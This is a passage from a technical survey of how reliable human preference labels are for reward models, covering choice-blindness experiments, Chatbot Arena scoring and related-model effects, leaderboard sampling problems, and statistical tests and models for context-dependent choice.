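Randomly flipping 10% of labels lowers an 80% win rate to 74%. Random flips move every win rate toward 50%, but they cannot reverse a majority unless more than half the labels flip. Systematic dependence on context can, as with the long answer, and collecting more labels from the same pool makes the misleading win rate more precise without correcting it.

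In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI responses to their own queries and judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but the sample is too small to establish that difference. Leaving ties aside, people who pick one response with a fixed probability of 80% each time would also match their earlier choice 68% of the time, so the overall figure is not evidence that context influenced the judgments.

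Wu tested for choice blindness, which is when people fail to notice that their choice has been misreported. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, a new page showed one response, described it as the participant's selection and asked for a justification. On four of these pages per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swapped trials. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it was factually wrong.

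The experiment does not show that 91% of preference labels are unreliable. The software recorded each choice before the swap, so the labels were correct. Participants had to remember unfamiliar text to spot the change, because the page showed neither the other response nor a label such as "A" or "B". Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some had noticed and said nothing. Nobody chose again between the original two responses, so the experiment can't show how many preferences would have changed.

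Wu sees the result as evidence that people construct preferences while answering. That may be right, but weak preferences and poor memory for text would explain it just as well. The participants' actual choices are more worrying for label quality, since they matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Some of that disagreement reflects differences in taste, because the original labels came from other people.

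In a separate experiment, Wu flipped stored labels and trained reward models on them. Flipping 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller of two models. This fits the formula, in which random flips shrink the gaps between responses but mostly preserve their order. The effect also depended on which labels were flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

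### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels don't reflect any preference. Their evidence comes from ratings on 100-point scales, not pairwise labels. In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

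They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, answers from people with no real opinion. This required judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the text. The label seems reasonable for a greeting, but the ratings don't rule out an influence from context. Annotators might rate the same greeting lower after a brilliant answer than after a broken one.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that the inconsistency cannot be symmetric noise around a shared average.

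That conclusion holds for these ratings, but it doesn't mean that inconsistency made people more tolerant. Annotators who rate almost everything above 90 have much less room to be inconsistent than those who use the middle of the scale. The less consistent annotators may also have sincerely seen less harm, in which case removing them changes whose opinions count. Removing the same number of annotators at random would show how much of the 18.6% comes from having fewer votes.

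Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. When the same annotator rated two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Some of these differences may be random rather than caused by the wording, since nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice. It is also unclear how much either problem would affect pairwise labels, because someone who rates everything 13 points less harmful than a colleague can still agree with them about which of two responses is worse.

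## Evidence from votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards provide the largest logs of preference labels that outsiders can study. Visitors write their own prompts, so two votes rarely concern the same pair of responses, but the same two models can be compared thousands of times. Researchers can therefore use the logs to test whether one score per model predicts how often each model beats each of the others. The logs are much less useful for testing whether a particular pair of responses would get the same label again.

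### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, types a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and then sees the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site's founders ranked about 50 models from the first 240,000 votes. They pooled all prompts and voters and fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single score. Leaderboards usually report such scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

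The site shows some pairs more often than others. Chiang and colleagues favored pairs for which another vote would reduce uncertainty the most, then weighted each vote by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability to estimate the scores that an even mix of all pairs would give. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the site uses.

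Unless one set of Bradley–Terry scores fits every pair of models, the scores depend on which models are on the leaderboard. Chiang and colleagues use error bars that remain valid when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but these describe uncertainty about the best-fitting scores. They don't measure how far the win rate predicted by those scores is from the true win rate for a particular pair.

### Votes between related models

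Choice theory predicts that the scores will be least accurate for near-copies, which matters here because language models come in families. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they sorted the model pairs into versions of the same model, different sizes within the same generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models.

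Meta's Llama 3, for example, came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger model won 64.7% of the 7,797 direct votes that picked a winner, but the product rule, applied to the two models' results against the same other opponents, predicts only 60.3%. The log-odds are ln(0.647/0.353) = 0.606 for the direct votes and ln(0.603/0.397) = 0.418 for the prediction, a ratio of 1.45. On the Elo scale, the direct votes put the models 105 points apart instead of the predicted 73. The chance error in the direct win rate is only about half a percentage point.

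To measure the effect across all pairs, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (score of i − score of j).

They set k to 1 for unrelated pairs and estimated one value of k for each kind of relation. They dropped ties and then any pair with fewer than 50 remaining votes.

| Relation | Pairs | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
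| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. The multiplier for sizes would raise the Llama prediction only to about 63%, so the Llama pair's result is more decisive than most.

A simpler calculation without fitted scores gives nearly the same answer, so the Bradley–Terry fit did not create the effect. For each pair with at least three shared opponents, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by votes against those opponents. If the product rule held, the slope of one against the other would be 1. It was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, but 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for models from one lab.

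The multipliers are larger for more closely related models, as Thurstone's model predicts if those models' errors are more strongly correlated. If errors for unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

### Checks on ties, prompts and timing

A newer Arena release, with 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, gave multipliers of 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for models from one lab. Together they differ clearly from 1 (p = 0.004), but with the same 50-vote minimum as before, each multiplier's interval reaches or nearly reaches 1. The newer votes support the claim that the effect exists but don't determine its size.

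Bakshi and colleagues also repeated the main analysis in many other ways, including these:

| Analysis of the 2023–2024 votes | Versions | Sizes | One lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win for each model | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Code prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Prompt mix matched to unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
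| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks of each model left out | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

How ties are treated makes the most difference. Voters declined to pick a winner in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, compared with 35% between unrelated models, so dropping ties discards a larger share of the votes between versions. The version effect shrinks by nearly half when the statistical model includes ties as a separate outcome.

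Timing could have caused a false effect because Arena often shows a new model against its predecessor just after launch, while the pair's votes against other models may come from different weeks. Fitting separate scores for each week removes that difference and hardly changes the multipliers. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching close together does not make votes more decisive.

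Prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation, since related models might do well on the same kinds of question. Bakshi and colleagues sorted the prompts into 20 topics and scored each model separately on each topic. In the newer release, this raised the multipliers instead of removing them, but prompts within a topic can still differ a lot.

### Similar wording

Answers from two versions of one model were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more similar in wording than answers from the average pair of models. In the 2025 votes, each standard deviation of similarity in wording multiplied decisiveness by 1.12. Once the analysis included this similarity, information about which models were related added almost nothing.

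In the 2024 votes, similarity in formatting, especially the use of lists, was the best single predictor, and family relations between models still improved prediction after accounting for it. In both releases, similar wording predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did. This suggests that a developer could identify risky pairs from the stored text alone, without knowing which models wrote it. These results do not establish that similar wording causes the effect, because some prompts, such as requests for code, also make answers look alike.

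### What a correction changes

Correcting for family relations barely affects Arena's ranking. The corrected and original scores have a rank correlation of 0.9999. Scores change by 2.2 Elo points on average, and none changes by more than 8. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the scores. A positive multiplier also changes only the predicted margin between two models, not which one has the higher score.

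The predicted margins between relatives are less reliable. On votes left out of the fitting, ordinary scores put the log-odds about 9% too close to even, and the correction roughly halved that error. But most of the improvement in predicting votes came from predicting ties. When Bakshi and colleagues learned a correction from the 2023–2024 votes and applied it unchanged to the 2025 release, the gain in predicting winners was indistinguishable from zero, and the multipliers tended to overcorrect. Developers therefore can't apply the 1.37 figure to their own logs as a constant.

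Direct votes between the two versions are better for a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues used their fitted model to simulate both direct votes and votes against unrelated opponents. With 1,000 votes against unrelated opponents, the estimated win rate was off by 3.0 percentage points, and most of that error would remain however many votes the developer added. 1,000 direct votes reduced the error to 1.5 points, and about 260 were enough to keep it within 3. The simulation assumes that the multipliers are right, but direct votes would be safer even if the multipliers were wrong.

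### Adding a third answer

Arena voters see only two answers at a time, so their votes can't be used to test whether a near-copy takes votes mainly from the model it resembles, as the red bus takes passengers from the blue one. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four language models as judges. They collected answers to 200 Arena prompts from eight inexpensive models, including two pairs of siblings that differed in version and two pairs that differed in size. The judges chose the best of three answers. In one condition, the answers came from a model, its sibling and an outsider. In another, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced the sibling. Under IIA, the odds of judges choosing the outsider over the first model would be the same in both conditions.

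Pooled over prompts, the sibling raised the log-odds in favor of the outsider by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), enough to turn an even split into 52.5% to 47.5% in the outsider's favor. The estimate was positive for all four judges. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 and its interval included zero, although two judges showed a clear shift of 0.12.

Pooling can create such a shift even if IIA holds for every prompt. Suppose model A is four times as likely as outsider T to win on one prompt, and T is four times as likely as A to win on another. Pooled over the two prompts, they tie. Now add a sibling that is exactly as good as A on both:

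| | A | Sibling | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that suits A | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Prompt that suits T | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Average | 30.6% | 30.6% | 38.9% |

The odds between A and T have not changed on either prompt, but T now leads A in the pooled results. The judges' choices at least partly fit this explanation. Two versions of one model tended to do well on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models.

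This matters for stored labels because a reward model scores a response to a given prompt, whereas Arena scores a model across all prompts. If related models break the product rule mainly because they do well and badly on the same prompts, a reward model trained on the same votes may not have this problem.

### Human ratings and summaries

The evidence from people is weaker. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues adjusted each rating for the model's average and spread, then measured how strongly the ratings of related models were still correlated. The correlation was 0.50 for versions of the same model, 0.27 for different sizes of the same model and 0.33 for models from the same lab, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Thurstone's explanation requires such correlations, but people's choices shifted clearly only when the screen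 included both Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1. Having both versions on the screen raised the log-odds of choosing an unrelated model by 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). PRISM contains only one other pair of versions, and the combined estimate for the two pairs was not clearly above zero.

A set of 177,467 human comparisons of summaries is closer to the data used to train reward models, because it includes pairs of responses from one policy to the same text. For these pairs, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), relative to comparisons between a human summary and a model's. But when they fitted the training and validation data separately, the multipliers fell to 1.02 and 1.08, neither clearly above 1. Pairs with more similar meanings also produced less decisive labels, the opposite of the pattern on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which seems right.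 We still don't know whether people judge two samples from one policy too decisively for a single score per response to explain, which is the most important question for reward models.

### Similarity, differences among voters, or attention

The Arena votes are observational, because the site and its visitors chose which models were compared on which prompts. A smaller dataset, MultiPref, assigned pairs of models by design. It gave multipliers of 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for models from one lab, but with only one or two pairs per relation, neither was clearly different from 1.

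Even perfect random assignment would not show why votes between related models are more decisive. Suppose a lab's old and new models share a chatty style that half of voters like and half dislike. The style raises either model's log-odds of beating an outsider by 1.5 in the first group and lowers them by 1.5 in the second. Every voter also favors the new model over the old one by 0.4 in log-odds, and the old one ties with the outsider overall. The new model then beats the old one 60% of the time, because the shared style cancels out. Against the outsider, it wins 87% of votes in one group and 25% in the other, or 56% overall. The product rule would therefore predict that it beats the old model only 56% of the time, although each voter follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Bakshi and colleagues cannot distinguish this explanation from one in which each voter judges similar answers more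 precisely.

Limited attention seems to predict the opposite effect, a multiplier below 1 for near-copies, because voters overlook the differences between them. Bakshi and colleagues present their results as evidence against this prediction, but near-copies also produce more ties. Voters who miss the difference may choose a tie while those who spot it vote decisively, and dropping ties would then hide much of the inattention. The multipliers stay above 1 when ties count as half wins, so inattention is not the dominant effect. Xing's model can also account for near-copies if shared text makes the remaining difference easier to find, so the votes contradict only the assumption that similar answers are always hard to tell apart.

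Xing tested the product rule on a smaller set of Arena votes, keeping 15,001 votes with a winner across 74 pairs of models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The rule failed by a small amount, and the failure was no longer clearly significant when ties counted as half wins (p = 0.06). No single cycle stood out, so the evidence comes from many small deviations.

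### Uneven sampling and retired models

Small deviations matter more when a leaderboard has to infer results it has not observed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 models that were on Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. Individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest share for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena had also effectively retired 205 models by cutting their sampling to almost nothing, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

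If the Bradley–Terry model were right and conditions stayed the same, uneven sampling would mostly make some scores less precise. Retiring a language model is a more serious problem because the mix of prompts changes over time, and the retired model's record comes only from the older mix. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Early comparisons mostly used the first task and later ones mostly the second, and retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking. If the second task makes up 80% of new prompts, B should win 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34% of comparisons with D, but going by the old record, we would expect B to win easily. Each old label may still be right for its prompt.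 Weighting every pair of models equally cannot correct the result, because it does not change the mix of prompts within each pair.

The simulation used invented win rates, so it doesn't show how wrong the actual ranking was. Singh and colleagues also warn that removing too many models could split the leaderboard into groups with no comparisons between them, leaving their relative scores undefined. Under its 2026 rules, Arena gives public models roughly equal chances of appearing, with exceptions such as new and leading models, and promises to publish a list of retired ones. These rules address the complaint about secrecy but not the outdated prompt mix.

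Private testing causes a different error, because some developers could test several variants and publish only the best score, which favors variants that got lucky. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The gap was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. In its reply, Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and said that it fades as new votes arrive. This error would occur even if judges were perfectly consistent, because it comes from selecting which results to publish.

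### Rankings that depend on a fixed baseline

Some leaderboards compare every model with one baseline instead of sampling many pairs. AlpacaEval does this with GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline and a language model as the judge. If the product rule held, the models would rank in the same order against any other baseline.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ranked models using each of 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists, and on average two lists gave a model the same rank 61% of the time. These figures make the rankings look less stable than they are, because a swap between two closely matched neighbors changes both ranks, and even a judge who obeyed the product rule would produce some swaps by chance.

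The underlying deviations were small. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The models' overall win rates contained no cycles, even though the judge's preferences on individual prompts were intransitive in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases across four groups of three models. The rate was highest when the three models were similar in strength. For a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was above 20% in every group, largely because that judge favored answers in one position.

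Xu and colleagues recommend comparing all the models with each other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. After a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also propose matching each new model only with opponents close to its estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, this takes about five pairings instead of 19 and gives nearly the same ranking. Both designs also create the loops of comparisons needed to test the product rule.

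### The machine translation contests and rising standards

Machine translation researchers had a similar dispute more than a decade earlier. In the annual WMT contest, judges ranked five translations of a sentence at a time, and the organizers split each ranking into ten pairs. A system's score was the share of pairs in which judges ranked it at least as high as its opponent. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar et al., 2011) questioned the rankings this produced. The score rises when a system happens to face weak opponents, and a tie between two near-copies counts in favor of both. *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) instead looked for the order that contradicted the pairwise results as little as possible. Some of its rankings were surprisingly different from the published ones. In 2017 the contest replaced relative rankings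 with individual scores from 0 to 100.

Individual scores don't depend on a chosen opponent, but the standard behind them can change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes comparing fixed versions of models. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs with enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters, identified by network address, also gave more of these votes over time, so the rise did not come only from new, harsher voters.

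Preferences between the two models were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of votes with a winner showed no trend, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the total change over seven months. This is good evidence that voters can become more demanding without changing which model they prefer. It is weaker evidence that individual labels stay the same, because the prompts differed and opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, at one point by 9.4 points, though the site had few votes then.

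Chen and colleagues found no sign that seeing a strong model made voters harsher in the next comparison. This is evidence against a short-lived contrast effect on "both are bad" votes. However, they did not test whether the previous comparison changed which answer voters preferred, as background contrast would.

Most of the rise in the standard was common to all the models, so it can be corrected for. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend for a model's own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer who stores absolute ratings could make the same correction by including some unchanged pairs of responses in every new batch.

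## Testing for dependence on the comparison set and correcting for it

Most of the evidence so far comes from logs collected for other purposes, or from people who judged something other than AI responses. A developer can test label stability directly by having annotators judge the same pairs again within randomly chosen comparison sets.

### A randomized relabeling test

The test starts with a fixed collection of pairs, preferably ones on which annotators are fairly evenly split, since a 95% win rate has little room to move. For each judgment, a random draw decides what else the annotator sees. The pair, the instructions and the pool of annotators stay the same. These are some useful contrasts:

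| What varies | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Third response on the screen | None | A near-copy of one of the two |
| Items judged just before | Ten strong responses | Ten weak responses |
| Point in the session | First ten tasks | Last ten tasks |
| Nothing (exact repeat) | Original surroundings | Original surroundings |

The developer then compares how often the two groups prefer response A. In the last row, the groups should differ only by chance, so a larger difference would suggest a mistake in the random assignment or the analysis. Some annotators should also judge the same pair twice in identical surroundings to show how often people change their answers for no visible reason.

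Annotators who see a third response should rank all three, so that differences in taste alone cannot shift the odds of A over B. Reading a third response also takes time, so it helps to also compare those odds between two different third responses, where the workload is roughly equal.

Small shifts take many labels to detect. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs

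n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels, where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates at which the two groups choose A. Telling 60% from 55% takes 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 labels per group.

| A's share falls from 60% to | Labels per group |
|---|---|
| 58% | 9,500 |
| 55% | 1,530 |
| 50% | 385 |
| 30% | 40 |

A very small experiment would detect a 30-point shift like the one Simonson and Tversky found for computers after one earlier choice.

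These numbers hold only if the labels are independent. If each annotator gives 20 labels, all in one group, and any two of their labels have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement rises from 1,530 to about 2,980. Most of this problem goes away if each annotator judges some pairs in both groups, because a person's habits then affect both.

Shifts in individual pairs can also cancel out in an average over all pairs. Suppose showing strong items beforehand raises A's share by 10 points in half the pairs and lowers it by 10 points in the rest. The average stays the same, so the developer should also look at the squared difference for each pair, as Rajput and colleagues did with Jev. With 100 pairs and 30 labels per pair in each group, chance alone produces an average squared difference of about 2 × 0.24 / 30 = 0.016. Real shifts of 10 points add 0.1² = 0.01. The average squared difference varies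 by only about 0.002 from one experiment to another, so these 6,000 labels would show clearly that some pairs shift, though not which ones.

Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, ran a test of this form with pictures of food. They asked 207 people which of three foods was most similar to a target. Each question had two versions that shared two foods and differed in the third, and each person saw one version at random. In one question, more people chose the kiwi than the raspberry when the third option was a strawberry, but more chose the raspberry when the third option was a pear. Across all questions, both statistical tests rejected IIA, one very clearly (p = 0.000015) and the other narrowly (p = 0.041).

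Corrêa and colleagues also estimated that the typical shift would turn an even split between two foods into about 60–40. They had picked those sets to provoke a shift, but a second survey with randomly generated sets still found a shift to about 57–43. This suggests that context effects are not limited to sets that researchers have carefully designed. But people in these surveys were judging similarity rather than quality, and the other options may matter more when people have to decide what "similar" means.

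Differences between people could also produce these results, so the researchers looked for participants whose answers were much more unusual than everyone else's. After they removed one outlier from the second survey, they found no clear sign of such differences (p = 0.27). But if half the participants always matched foods by color and the other half by shape, everyone's answers would be equally unusual, and this check would miss the split. Asking the same people both versions, some time apart, would be a better check.

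### What pairwise labels cannot reveal

A test for one suspected effect needs far fewer labels than a test for every possible failure of IIA. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020), Seshadri and Ugander prove that any general test with a low worst-case error rate needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of options. Twenty responses form 190 pairs but 1,048,555 sets of two or more. IIA could fail in any of these sets, and small failures in opposite directions are hard to tell from noise. A test that covers only pairs needs far fewer samples, but it can detect only failures of the product rule.

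Pairwise labels can't determine some other quantities, however many pairs a developer collects. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a version of Thurstone's model that lets the correlation between errors differ from pair to pair. They prove that many combinations of average values and correlations give exactly the same pairwise win rates. In Debreu's bus example, every pair splits evenly whether or not the errors for the two buses are correlated.

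Adding choices among three responses solves this problem. Judges who prefer B to C either like B best of the three or rank A first and B second. Therefore,

P(A first, B second, C third) = P(B beats C) − P(B is the favorite of the three).

If 55% of judges prefer B to C and 35% rank B first of the three responses, then the other 20% who prefer B to C must rank the responses A, B, C. The same subtraction gives the shares of the other five rankings. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these shares determine the averages and correlations, apart from changes of scale and shared shifts that affect no choice.

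The subtraction assumes that adding A does not change anyone's preference between B and C. If A makes B look better, as a decoy would, B's share of the three-way choices could exceed its share against C, and the calculation would give a negative number of judges. So three-way choices can be used to infer the correlations only if label stability holds. Having judges rank all three responses avoids the subtraction, but the rankings may still differ from the preferences the same judges would express when comparing two responses at a time.

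Learning from three-way choices helped only a little on real data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two others the person would prefer. On one set of sushi rankings, the model that learned from three-way choices was right 68% of the time, versus 66% for a model with one score per item. In 15 other tests on films, jokes and sushi, it did no better. The gains were much larger in simulations where all items were equally popular on average, so three-way choices may be most useful when responses differ more in style than in quality.

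Raheja and Pochhi report a similar limit when annotators have different preferences. The mix of preferences in the population cannot be identified from pairwise labels alone, and requires rankings of at least three responses. If a log identifies its annotators, several pairwise labels from one person can be combined into a ranking, which may partly make up for this, but it would need many labels per person.

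### When different people see different sets

Even a log with sets of many sizes can mislead if the people who judge one set differ from those who judge another. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) call this problem choice-set confounding in their paper *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*. They illustrate it with people choosing a pet:

| | Cat people | Dog people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 25% | 75% |
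| Chance of choosing the dog, with or without a fish on offer | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of seeing a set that includes a fish | 25% | 75% |

Among people who see only a cat and a dog, dog people and cat people are equally common, so the dog gets 50% of the choices. Among those who also see a fish, 90% are dog people, so the dog gets 70%. The fish changed nobody's choice, but it looks as if offering it made the dog more attractive, in violation of regularity. The same could happen in annotation if a vendor sends sets with a long technical answer to programmers and other sets to everyone else.

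The correction weights each choice by the inverse of the chance that someone of the chooser's type would see that set. Suppose 300 of 400 cat people and 300 of 1,200 dog people see the set without a fish. Each cat person had a 75% chance of seeing it and so counts as 1/0.75 = 1.33 people, for a total of 400. Each dog person had a 25% chance and so counts as 1/0.25 = 4, for a total of 1,200. The weighted group matches the population, and the dog's share is 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 75% = 62.5%. The same calculation gives 62.5% for the set with a fish, so the apparent effect disappears. Propensity weighting for a new policy uses the same principle, but the weights here correct for who saw a set rather than which policy produced it.

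This works only if the log records every trait that affected both what people preferred and which sets they saw, and if every kind of person had some chance of seeing each set. The developer can instead include people's traits in the model of their choices, but those traits must then account for all relevant differences in preference, which is usually harder to satisfy. A developer can also combine the two methods, as doubly robust estimators do, but the estimates become noisier.

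Tomlinson and colleagues applied the weighting to hotel bookings on Expedia, where the hotels people see depend on what they searched for. Price appeared to matter much less after weighting, and the influence of the other hotels' prices shrank but did not disappear. The drop in price's importance is plausible, since people who see only suitable hotels can choose the cheapest. The researchers had no bookings from randomly chosen lists, so they could not check which estimates were more accurate.

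This problem has no statistical solution if the log contains no information about the people making the choices. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that people with perfectly consistent preferences can produce any pattern of choice probabilities when the sets they see depend on who they are. The relabeling test avoids the problem because it assigns sets to people at random.

### Scores that depend on the whole set

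If the test shows that the comparison set matters, a developer can fit a model that allows for it. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose the context-dependent random utility model. It replaces the single score per response with a number u_xz for each ordered pair, which measures how much the presence of z raises or lowers the appeal of x. A response's total in a set C is

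U(x in C) = sum of u_xz over every other response z in C,

and its chance of being the favorite is

P(x from C) = e^U(x in C) / (sum of e^U(y in C) over every response y in C).

When only A and B are shown, the log-odds of A over B are u_AB − u_BA. Adding C changes them by u_AC − u_BC, so the odds stay the same only if C affects both responses equally. Suppose labelers choose A over B 60% of the time when only those two are shown, and that u_AC is −0.1 and u_BC is −0.6. Adding C then raises the log-odds from 0.41 to 0.91, and A gets 71% of the choices that go to either A or B.

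The model can also reproduce Debreu's bus example. If u_AB and u_BA are both −0.69 and all the other numbers are zero, every pair splits evenly, but in the set of three, A and B get 25% each and C gets 50%. If all the numbers are zero, every pair still splits evenly, but each response gets a third of the three-way choices. A developer therefore cannot tell from pairwise labels which numbers are right. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size, whatever that size is, are never enough to determine the numbers. With more than three responses, choices from every pair and every set of three are enough.

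The model requires a lot of data. For 20 responses, it has 379 free parameters, compared with 19 for Bradley–Terry, and there are 1,140 possible sets of three. Seshadri and colleagues also offer a smaller version, which gives each response two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects other responses and one for how they affect it. This version has fewer parameters but still requires sets of different sizes.

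The model can also be used to test IIA, because Luce's formula is a special case of it. The developer fits both and checks whether the larger model improves the fit by more than chance would explain. In simulations with six options, this test wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time, as it should. A test against a completely general model rejected IIA far too often unless the sample was large.

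But a test can reject IIA even when the set influenced no one. Seshadri and colleagues rejected IIA (p = 10⁻⁷) using surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to shops. Tomlinson and colleagues later noted that whoever prepared the data had inferred people's options from their circumstances. For example, walking was an option only for trips of less than four miles, and driving only for people with a license and a car. After Tomlinson and colleagues controlled for travelers' characteristics, the context-dependent model no longer fit significantly better for either work trips (p = 0.08) or shopping trips (p = 0.36). A small context effect is still possible, but most of the apparent effect probably came from different people having different options.

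A confounded model can still predict well as long as the same kinds of people keep seeing the same kinds of comparison sets. Its predictions can fail when a developer changes the sets, as happens when a new policy supplies the responses.

The basic model can score a new policy only if the policy reuses responses from the log, because a new response has no values of u. Versions that describe responses by their features can score new responses too. In the linear context logit, which Tomlinson and colleagues used for the hotels, the weight on each feature depends on the average features of the set. For instance, brevity could count for more when the other responses are long.

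Neural versions can learn more complicated influences. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that turns each option's features into a list of numbers, averages information across the set, and uses the average to adjust each option's list. One layer of averaging and adjusting captures how individual options influence each other, and each further layer can capture the joint influence of one more option. With two layers, the network can represent a response that gains appeal only when two particular rivals are both present, which adding up the rivals' separate influences cannot do. Zhang and colleagues report that the network predicts at least as well as its strongest competitors. Its main advantage over earlier neural models is that a developer can limit how many options interact and see which interactions matter.

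To score a new policy with such a network, a developer needs features that capture what judges care about and a log of choices from varied comparison sets. The developer also has to decide what the new responses will be compared with, because their scores depend on the set. If the log contains only pairs, it has no data on how a third response would affect judges' choices, even if the network returns predictions for sets of three.

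### Models that score pairs

When the problem is extrapolation to new pairs, a developer can keep pairwise labels but drop the assumption that each response has a single score. A pair-scoring model takes both responses as input and returns a number s(A, B), with s(B, A) = −s(A, B). The probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A, B))). These probabilities need not obey the product rule. Bower and Balzano's salient-features model, in which the features that count depend on the pair, is also a model of this kind.

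*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version called the general preference model, which represents each response as a list of numbers. With two numbers per response, the score is

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

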